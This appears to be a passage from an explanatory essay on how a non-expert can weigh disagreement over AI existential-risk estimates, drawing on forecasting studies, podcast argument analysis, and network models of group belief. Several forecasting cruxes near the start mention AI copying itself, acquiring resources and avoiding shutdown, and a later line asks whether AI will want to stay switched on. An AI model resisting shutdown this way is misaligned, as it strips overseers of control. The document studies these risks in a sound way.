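The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and turned the 33 most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all about events by 2030. For each event, participants said how likely it was and what their estimate of the risk would be if it happened. The researchers could then calculate what the estimate would have to be if it didn't happen.

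Suppose Alice puts the risk at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will learn to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and would raise her estimate to 28% if it did. If it doesn't, her estimate must be (20 − 0.35 × 28) / 0.65, or 15.7%. A good crux has to be reasonably likely and make a real difference to the estimate, so an event that would alarm everyone but almost certainly won't happen is a poor one.

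The table gives each group's median answers for six of the questions. The medians in a row can come from different people, so they don't always average out to the group's overall estimate.

| Event by 2030 | Worried group's risk estimate if it happens | If it doesn't | Sceptics' risk estimate if it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 22.8% | 1% | 0.1% |
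| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 6% | 32.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 28% | 16.7% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 2% | 23.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 40% | 18.9% | 0.2% | 0.12% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 20% | 23.8% | 0.12% | 0.1% |

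Answering the question about evaluators was expected to narrow the gap between the groups the most, but only slightly. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would shrink the gap for a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Most of that reduction came from the more likely case, in which evaluators find nothing and the worried participant becomes a little less worried.

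For each group, the most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. If leading alignment researchers became much less worried, the worried group's estimate would fall to 6%, but the median sceptic's wouldn't change. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were treating such a change of mind as a sign of new evidence. That is reasonable, but it also means that both groups were deferring to other people, though not to the same ones.

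The groups agreed on more than their estimates suggest. Both thought AI had about a 90% chance of outperforming people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The worried group gave a 40% chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. So much of the dispute was about how soon things might go wrong.

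The two groups also set up the problem differently. Sceptics tended to list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out. If there are four and each has a 30% chance, the risk is below 1%. Worried participants tended to list the things that must go right for humanity to survive. If there are three, the risk is 27% even if each has a 90% chance. Both calculations are correct, so a reader who has only set up the problem one way should try the other before trusting the result.

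### Causes and forecasts more than facts

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for cruxes without bringing anyone together. They used three language models to extract arguments about AI from episodes of Lex Fridman's interview podcast released between 2018 and March 2026. The models divided each argument into premises about facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. They then compared more than 9,000 pairs of conclusions about existential risk, each pairing an optimistic conclusion with a pessimistic one by another speaker, and looked for premises that contradicted each other.

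Of the contradictions that didn't merely follow from others, 40% were about causes, 26% about forecasts, 19% about facts and 11% about values. Facts made up 39% of the premises, so they were disputed about half as often as they would have been if every kind of premise were equally likely to be disputed.

One of the pairs was Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligent AI indefinitely. Both consider human extinction unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and expects well-behaved AI systems to contain the bad ones. Yampolskiy expects systems to keep improving and eventually to modify themselves, and thinks humanity would get no second chance after a failure. Looking up what today's models can do would settle little of their disagreement.

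That is awkward for the example reader, because facts are the easiest thing to learn from books. Someone may know far more about current AI models than a sceptical neighbour without having considered the point on which the two disagree.

The guests of one podcast are not a fair sample of experts, and what they say in an interview may not be what convinced them. Language models had to supply at least one unstated premise for about three-quarters of the conclusions in the whole collection. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they checked the arguments against summaries that language models had written. They also didn't check the later sorting of disagreements into types, which can depend on wording. For example, "safety training fails on more capable models" could be classed as a fact, a forecast or a claim about causes.

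Koçak and colleagues point out that the adversarial collaboration also found little conflict over values. It did find that worried participants trusted long theoretical arguments more than sceptics did. A disagreement about which kind of evidence to trust does not clearly fit any of the five types, so the podcast analysis may have missed it or counted it as something else.

### Stating the other side's case

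In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed the *ideological Turing test*, in which someone answers questions as if they held the opposing view, and people who really hold it try to spot the impostor. It resembles the game in which Harry Collins passed as a physicist. The test is worth trying because someone who can't state a view in terms its holders accept may be rejecting something nobody believes.

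The adversarial collaboration included an easier version of this test. At the end, each participant listed the best arguments on both sides. The lists that sceptics wrote for the worried group largely matched the worried group's own, and vice versa. Rosenberg and colleagues compared the lists themselves rather than using judges who didn't know who had written each one.

Sceptics were much more likely than concerned participants to say that a leading argument for concern was the need to prepare for terrible outcomes, even unlikely ones. That is a reason to be careful, but it does not support an estimate of 25%. Anyone who thinks it is the main reason behind a high estimate has misunderstood the estimate.

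Both groups did well on this exercise, yet their final probability estimates still differed by more than a factor of 100, so at least one group understood the other's case and was still badly wrong. Passing the test is therefore only weak support for disagreeing, though failing it is a good reason to keep reading. It is also easy to pass by memorising stock phrases or asking a chatbot for a summary, but harder to fake if a real sceptic asks follow-up questions.

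### Predicting the answer to an objection

A more demanding test is to write down one's best objection to an expert's view, predict the reply, and then compare the prediction with what the expert says. A reader who is surprised by the reply has probably missed something, as most people would have in Collins's argument with Barry Barish over detector noise.

In the adversarial collaboration, some of the worried experts said they would become more worried if evaluators found that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Others said they would become somewhat less worried, because the finding would mean that evaluators were good enough to catch the behaviour. Most people would probably predict only the first response, which overlooks how much these experts' estimates depend on the quality of the testing.

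Being able to predict what experts will say shows only that a reader knows the debate beyond its opening arguments, not that the reader is right about AI.

The most common way to cheat, often unintentionally, is to choose an objection whose standard reply one has already read. Another is to predict something vague, such as "they'll say it's speculative", and count almost any answer as a success. It helps to write down the specific reason the expert will give and how far the objection will move their estimate, then let someone else judge how well the prediction matches the reply.

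### Tracing a few claims to their sources

Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes what he calls *minimal-trust investigations*. He suspends his usual trust in other people's judgement about a single claim, such as that insecticide-treated bed nets prevent deaths from malaria. He works through the evidence for and against it until, ideally, he can keep up with experts on that narrow point. This takes so long that people can do it for only a few of their beliefs, but those few investigations give some idea of how far to trust the sources behind their other beliefs.

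Checking can turn up real errors in good work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* presented one result as the probability that experts gave to a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030. The survey had asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that events most resembled that scenario, and the average answer was 23%. An expert who was sure progress would be slow could still expect 23% of the panel to disagree. Readers on a discussion site, including one called titotal, objected to the wording, and the institute corrected it.

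Those readers were justified in a *narrow disagreement*, one about a single specific claim. They only needed to compare the result with the question, not to know more about AI than the panel. Being right about the wording gave them no reason to think the panel's forecasts were too high or too low.

Someone who checks only a few claims can easily miss a problem. If a fifth of a book's claims are wrong and a reader checks five at random, there is a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that all five will be correct. With ten, the chance is 11%. Readers who choose the claims themselves will probably do worse, because they tend to pick ones with a clear footnote. The premise that matters most may have no source to trace. Nobody can look up whether a future AI will want to stay switched on, for example. If Koçak and colleagues are right, most disagreements about existential risk concern premises of this kind, about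 causes and the future.

### Forecasts that someone can score

Forecasting gives people a regular way to find out that they are wrong, which reading does not. A reader who made fifty forecasts about AI over the next year would have a rough check on their calibration. If only half of the things they call 80% likely happen, they have a strong reason to trust their 40% less.

A good result is much weaker evidence about the 40%, because accuracy on short-range questions in the tournament had almost no relation to people's estimates of existential risk. It is stronger evidence if the questions are close to the disputed premise. For example, a reader who thinks governments will react too slowly to AI could forecast whether particular laws will pass by their deadlines.

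Forecasts about what AI can do are more exciting but often less relevant. In 2023 the median worried participant thought it 10% likely that AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, and the median sceptic thought it 20% likely. AI has since helped to solve some open mathematical problems. Anyone who predicted this deserves credit, but going by the groups' own answers, it should hardly have changed either side's estimate of the risk.

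A forecaster can also look well calibrated without knowing anything, by giving a 2% chance to each of fifty things that hardly ever happen. Comparing one's forecasts with other people's on the same questions makes this much harder.

### Whether new reading still changes the estimate

If ten more hours of reading or thinking could still move a reader's estimate from 40% to 15%, the reader has not yet done enough of either to put much weight on the difference between 40% and 5%. In the adversarial collaboration, the worried group considered how two AI disasters with increasing death tolls would change their estimates of the risk. When they spent about ten minutes on the question, their median answer was 37%. When they spent about an hour on a version of it, the median was 17%, below the group's starting estimate. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%, so the median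 may not mean much, but more thought can clearly change quick judgements about this subject a lot.

An estimate that has stopped changing can be just as misleading. The sceptics' median hardly changed over two months, and neither did most of the worried group's estimates, so at least one group had settled on a number far from the truth.

One cause of false stability is reading only one side. The thirtieth article in favour of a conclusion mostly repeats the other twenty-nine, so it doesn't change the reader's view, and they may conclude that they have seen all the important arguments. The first good article against the conclusion might still change their view a great deal. Peter McCluskey, who took part in the 2022 tournament, wrote afterwards that he had spent so much time on the discussion site LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten that some smart people considered recent AI advances mostly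 hype. He was therefore unprepared to explain why he disagreed with them. Rosenberg and colleagues quote this as a possible reason why the tournament changed so few minds.

A better test is for the reader to ask someone who disagrees with them for the best thing that person has read, and see how their own estimate of the risk changes. Before opening it, the reader should be unsure whether their estimate will rise or fall. If they already know they will find it unconvincing, their reaction will reflect loyalty to their view more than knowledge of the subject.

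Stubborn people pass even this version of the test, because nothing they read changes their minds. A reader who passes should at least be able to name a sceptical argument that lowered their estimate, even by a percentage point or two.

### The example reader on one premise

Suppose the reader and the experts both put the first two steps of the three-step account of an AI catastrophe at 80% and 60%. The reader puts the chance that society will then fail to stop the damage at 80%, and the experts put it at 10%, so their overall estimates are about 38% and 5%. The whole gap comes from the last step, which is still too broad to investigate.

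One of its premises is that a serious but limited AI disaster would frighten governments into imposing effective controls before a larger one. Suppose the experts think this is 80% likely and the reader initially thinks it is 40% likely. The reader can argue that AI researchers might be wrong because the question is about politics, but that explanation would apply equally if the researchers had been too pessimistic.

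The reader now tries to state the optimists' case. Only a few companies can build the most advanced AI, the public is already uneasy about it, and in 2020 governments shut down much of the world economy within weeks to slow a pandemic. An optimist agrees that this is roughly their view.

The reader then looks at what followed some past disasters. In 1986, within months of the Chernobyl accident, countries agreed to warn each other about nuclear accidents. But a treaty setting general safety duties for nuclear power plants did not come into force until 1996. Before sending this objection to a specialist in disaster policy, the reader predicts the specialist will reply that governments already take AI more seriously than they took nuclear safety.

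The specialist says instead that the reader has counted treaties and overlooked emergency orders. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Germany ordered its oldest reactors offline within days. The reader had not thought of this, so they fail the test. They recount their cases with emergency orders included and raise their figure from 40% to 60%. As they add further cases that the specialist recommends, the figure stays between 55% and 65%. Over the next year, the reader forecasts whether governments will meet their own deadlines for AI rules, and does slightly better than most people who answer the same questions.

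The reader now has decent grounds for saying 60% where the experts say 80%. The reader's disagreement is half as large as it was at the start, and they understand the reasons for it much better.

Its effect on the overall risk depends on the other numbers in the calculation. Suppose the experts got their 10% for society's failure by multiplying a 20% chance that governments don't act in time by a 50% chance that nothing else, such as companies' own precautions, stops the damage. Replacing the 20% with the reader's 40% doubles society's chance of failure to 20%. The overall risk becomes 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.2, or about 10%.

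So the reader's argument supports a figure of about 10%, not 40%. Even if only governments could stop the damage, the total would be just 19%. To return to 40%, the reader would also have to show something else, perhaps that the controls themselves would often fail, and apply the same tests to that premise.

The same narrow point should raise different experts' estimates by different amounts. An expert who starts at 5% and accepts it should move to about 10%. A sceptic might start at 0.1% because they are almost sure that developers will give AI the intended goals. They could accept everything the reader has found out about governments and move only to 0.2%.

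## Stating and acting on a disputed risk estimate

The most accurate estimate a reader can form may not be the best one to tell other people. Under the assumptions that gave the reader's own judgement a weight of 20%, the reader should believe the risk is about 8%. But someone collecting opinions learns more from hearing that the reader reached 40% from the arguments alone, because the 8% mostly repeats the panel's answer.

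### How one opinion comes to look like five

Suppose five colleagues take turns saying how likely they think an AI catastrophe is. Going by the arguments alone, Ann would say 40% and the others 5% each, an average of 12%. Ann speaks first and says 40%. Each of the others then averages their own 5% with the mean of the estimates given so far, so they announce about 22%, 18%, 16% and 15%.

The average of the five announcements is 22%, and Ann's opinion accounts for almost half of it instead of a fifth. An outsider hears five informed people each put the risk at about 15% or more, and can't know that four of them would have said 5% on their own. Each of the four may still have been sensible to defer, since Ann might have known something they didn't.

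In the information cascades that Coady describes, people go further and ignore their own evidence completely. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, gives the example of a bag that contains mostly red or mostly blue marbles. People take turns drawing three marbles in private and announcing which colour they think is more common. In one case, the first three people announce red, and the fourth draws two blues and a red. The first person must have drawn at least two reds, which is at least as strong evidence for red as the fourth person's draw is for blue, so the fourth person says red too. The second and third announcements add little evidence, because those people might also have drawn two blues and reasoned the same way.

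Suppose two-thirds of the marbles in the bag are one colour, and red and blue are equally likely to be that colour. After the first five people all say red, the odds are about 10 to 1 in favour of red. Even if the sixth person drew three blue marbles, that would multiply the odds of blue by only 8, so they say red whatever they draw, and so does everyone after them. A hundred people saying red are then no better evidence than the first five. If the bag is in fact mostly blue, there is about a 6% chance that the first five all say red and mislead the rest, even though the hundred people's 300 marbles, if pooled, would almost certainly have given the right answer.

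According to Zollman, groups in laboratory versions of this game also fail to use all the information they have. Some participants trust their own draw when they would do better to follow the others. This can help the group, because the people after them learn something new.

### When sharing less helps a group

Deference can also stop a group from gathering evidence. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007), four medical researchers consider a new treatment that is in fact better than the old one. They put the probability that it is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each works on the treatment they favour, so only the last two test the new one. Both happen to get results that count slightly against it, which has a 16% chance of occurring.

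If all four hear both results, their estimates fall to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. Everyone gives up on the new treatment, so no more evidence about it arrives. If the most optimistic researcher had known only her own result, her estimate would still have been 56%, and she would have tested the treatment again.

Zollman then simulated small groups of researchers on a computer. Groups in which each researcher heard from only two neighbours found the better treatment more often than groups in which everyone heard from everyone else, but took much longer.

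That result holds only when the problem is very hard. In Zollman's simulations, the old treatment worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) tested larger differences with groups of six. When the new treatment worked 51% of the time, groups that shared less succeeded only about two percentage points more often, and at 53% the advantage had disappeared. Larger groups also gained little from sharing less. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original figures, the group that shared everything succeeded 99.12% of the time and took 20 rounds on average, while the group that shared little always succeeded but took 1,977 rounds.

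Rosenstock and colleagues accept that a group benefits from disagreeing for a while, but conclude that cutting communication is poor advice because adding researchers or collecting more data brings the same benefit faster. *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks* (Jonard, Reijula and Marengo, 2025) likewise treats reduced contact as only one of five ways to stop a group settling on a bad theory too soon. Disagreement can also last too long. *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2009) found that either limited information or extreme starting beliefs can preserve disagreement, but that a group with both never agrees.

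Who talks to whom also matters. Stein, Cruz and colleagues (2026), in *Free Information Disrupts Even Bayesian Crowds*, simulated 100 people who reason perfectly and share their evidence honestly. Unlimited sharing gave the best results when people talked to anyone, and the worst when they talked mostly to those who already agreed with them, because those who started with misleading evidence passed each other more of it. Worried and unworried AI researchers often talk mainly to their own side, so they may gain more from talking to the other side than from saying less.

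Zollman's effect appears in hard problems with little data, and existential risk is one of them. But nobody can say which settings of the model match existential risk, and Frey and Šešelja argue in *What is the epistemic function of highly idealized agent-based models* that such simulations don't justify conclusions about real science. The example of the four researchers still shows how a group can lose a good idea when everyone acts on the same opinion.

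### Giving two numbers

People can avoid most of the double counting by stating their independent impression and their all-things-considered credence separately. If Ann's colleagues had each given both numbers, the outsider could have averaged the impressions and got 12%. The colleagues could still have taken Ann's view into account in their all-things-considered credences.

Aird's own impression, given as an example in *Independent impressions*, is that a permanent dystopia may well be more likely than extinction, but few people who have studied existential risk seem to agree. Aird reports this impression but bases career decisions on a belief adjusted for that disagreement.

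People who disagree about a risk may need to share how strongly they believe the theories behind their estimates, as well as the estimates themselves. Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, simulated two groups investigating combustion, one of which could see only changes in gas and the other only changes in mass. When the groups shared only what each theory predicted, the gas group kept favouring the wrong theory. When they also shared how strongly they favoured each theory, both groups came to favour the right one. Similarly, two people discussing AI risk can agree on what would follow from a sudden leap in AI abilities but disagree about whether to expect one, so they should also say how likely they think such a leap is.

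Giving two numbers has drawbacks. Listeners may remember only the more alarming one, as some did with Hinton's. A speaker can also exploit the gap by arguing for 40% and retreating to 8% when someone proposes a bet. Impressions that come from the same book are still not independent, so it helps to name the main sources as well.

Keeping the two numbers apart takes effort. A commenter on Aird's post suggests that people whose main contribution is their opinions should concentrate on reasons and partly ignore what others conclude. This would make their opinions more useful to others but less useful for their own decisions. That may suit a researcher, but it is a serious drawback for someone who mainly wants to know what to do.

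### When 5% and 40% support the same decision

Suppose a catastrophe would do 100 units of damage and a precaution would certainly prevent it. The precaution is worth taking if it costs less than 100 times the probability of the catastrophe. If it costs 1 unit, the risk has to be above 1%, and if it costs 20 units, above 20%. The table shows the expected gain or loss in units.

| Estimate of the risk | Precaution that costs 1 | Precaution that costs 20 |
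|---|---|---|
| 5% (the panel) | +4 | −15 |
| 8% (the reader, all things considered) | +7 | −12 |
| 40% (the reader's independent impression) | +39 | +20 |

The reader and the panel can agree on the cheap precaution without settling their dispute. Someone campaigning for it doesn't need to defend the 40% estimate, and may lose support by trying. Only the case for the expensive precaution depends on who is right, and the reader's own all-things-considered estimate counts against taking it.

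These thresholds assume that the precaution always works. If the cheap precaution would prevent only one catastrophe in ten, it is worth taking only when the risk is above 10%, and the panel's estimate and the reader's impression no longer lead to the same decision. A disagreement about whether a safety law would work can therefore matter as much as a disagreement about the size of the risk.

### Averaging the experts or playing safe

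When a decision depends on the risk estimate and the experts are divided, one option is to act on the average of their estimates. Someone who thinks the right figure is equally likely to be 1% or 30% should act as if it were 15.5%, because the expected damage depends only on that average.

But a few people can largely determine an average. If nine experts say 0.1% and a tenth says 50%, the plain mean is about 5%, while averaging in log-odds gives 0.2%. A precaution that is justified only if the risk is at least 1% would therefore be justified by the plain mean but not by the log-odds average. In the contest essay *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates argues that "means are misleading" when estimates of AI risk vary this widely. As with the reader and the panel, the log-odds figure is better if all ten experts are making rough guesses at the same number.

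Averaging estimates can also produce a plan that suits none of them. If one engineer expects no flood and another expects three metres of water, a wall 1.5 metres high will be either unnecessary or too low.

Another option is to give high estimates extra weight because extinction is irreversible, whereas people can usually drop a precaution they turn out not to need. This is a good argument for temporary measures while evidence is still coming in, but a weaker one for raising the probability. The permanence of extinction already makes the damage larger. If the damage is 1,000 units instead of 100, the precaution that costs 20 is worth taking at a probability of 2%. Raising the probability as well counts permanence twice and gives the most influence to whoever names the highest figure. Some precautions are also hard to undo. For example, a world authority with control over all advanced computing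 might never give it up.

### Whether governments should ignore the numbers

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not base policy on these estimates at all. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways to justify a probability:

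- Past cases, as when an insurer counts accidents among similar drivers. Human extinction caused by AI has no similar cases.
- A reliable theory. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they know how often small ones hit and understand the physics. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI and how governments will handle it.
- The forecaster's judgement, backed by a good record. But a record on elections is no evidence of skill at predicting extinction.

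Narayanan and Kapoor add that even a long record would hardly reveal a forecaster who exaggerates very small risks. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would score better. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting it.

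The point about scoring is correct for disputes such as 1% against one in a million. But if the right answer were 5% and someone kept saying 40%, about twenty forecasts of similar, unrelated events would almost always expose the mistake, though no such events exist.

Narayanan and Kapoor limit their argument to public policy and accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. They want governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. They also want governments to reject restrictions on AI development, because they think these would probably increase the risk.

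A reader replied under the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is also hard to be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or would make things worse. The condition that a policy must help even if the risk is negligible rules out the precaution in the table that costs 1 unit, since that precaution has no benefit if there is no risk. A government that refuses it for this reason is acting as if the risk were below 1%, which is also an estimate that nobody has justified.

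Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict other people's freedom. That is a reasonable political principle, and it explains why a law needs a better justification than a private choice, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) also defends using probabilities in policy, and discloses that she works for the forecasting site Metaculus. Explicit forecasts at least let people check later who was right about AI progress.

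Their advice that forecasters explain their methods and evidence is sound whoever is right about the rest.

Another commenter raised a problem that better forecasts would not solve. Someone who is sure that governments would deflect an approaching asteroid may put the risk of an impact near zero, but that estimate is no reason to cancel the deflection. People need to know the risk without a precaution to judge whether it is worthwhile. For AI, that risk is hard even to define, because companies try to make their systems controllable anyway to sell them.

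### Careers, votes, advice and public claims

**Choosing a career** leaves the most room for acting on an independent impression. Much of the harm from a mistake falls on the person who makes it, and a field benefits when some people pursue ideas that most of their colleagues doubt. A commenter on Aird's post points out that if everyone acted on the same belief, too many would choose the same work. People also tend to do better work when they understand the reasons for their plan.

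Aird replies that people's skills differ. If Alice and Bob are each far better suited to the problem the other thinks matters most, both may do more good by swapping problems. For the example reader, the gap between 8% and 40% may matter less than whether they would be good at the job. They can still usefully ask whether they would regret the choice if the panel turned out to be right.

Voting already combines many people's opinions, so voters have some reason not to copy each other. But the jury result that Daoust uses requires each voter to be right more than half the time. If 99 independent voters are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 2% of the time. A voter who has no idea whether a technical safety rule would work should therefore rely on people who do. Voters should use their own judgement about how much risk a society should accept in return for the benefits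 of AI, because specialists have no such authority on that question.

**When advising someone**, an adviser should give their all-things-considered estimate and the range of expert opinion. A doctor who privately doubts a standard treatment should still tell the patient that most doctors recommend it. The adviser should also check whether the estimate matters to the decision. If a friend asks whether to stop saving for a pension because of AI, even the reader's estimate of 40% over a hundred years leaves at least a 60% chance that the friend will live in a world where the money is useful.

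**Public claims** need the most care, because strangers can't ask questions and may repeat the number without the explanation. A non-specialist who dissents in public should disclose how they reached their view and how far it differs from the experts'. The example reader could say that:

- they have no training in AI and have read about it for some 100 hours, mostly by authors they can name;
- the question is whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years, which includes outcomes short of extinction;
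- the arguments seem to them to support 40%, but they believe about 8% after taking the experts into account;
- the median was 5% in a large survey of AI researchers, and 25% among AI safety leaders, who were asked about all causes;
- most of their disagreement with the researchers is about whether governments would act in time, and they would lower their estimate if governments started meeting their own deadlines for AI rules.

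They should also mention any job or donation that gives them an interest in the answer. Few newspapers would print all of this. If there is room for only one number, it should be the 8%, because people will probably take a number given alone as the speaker's considered belief.
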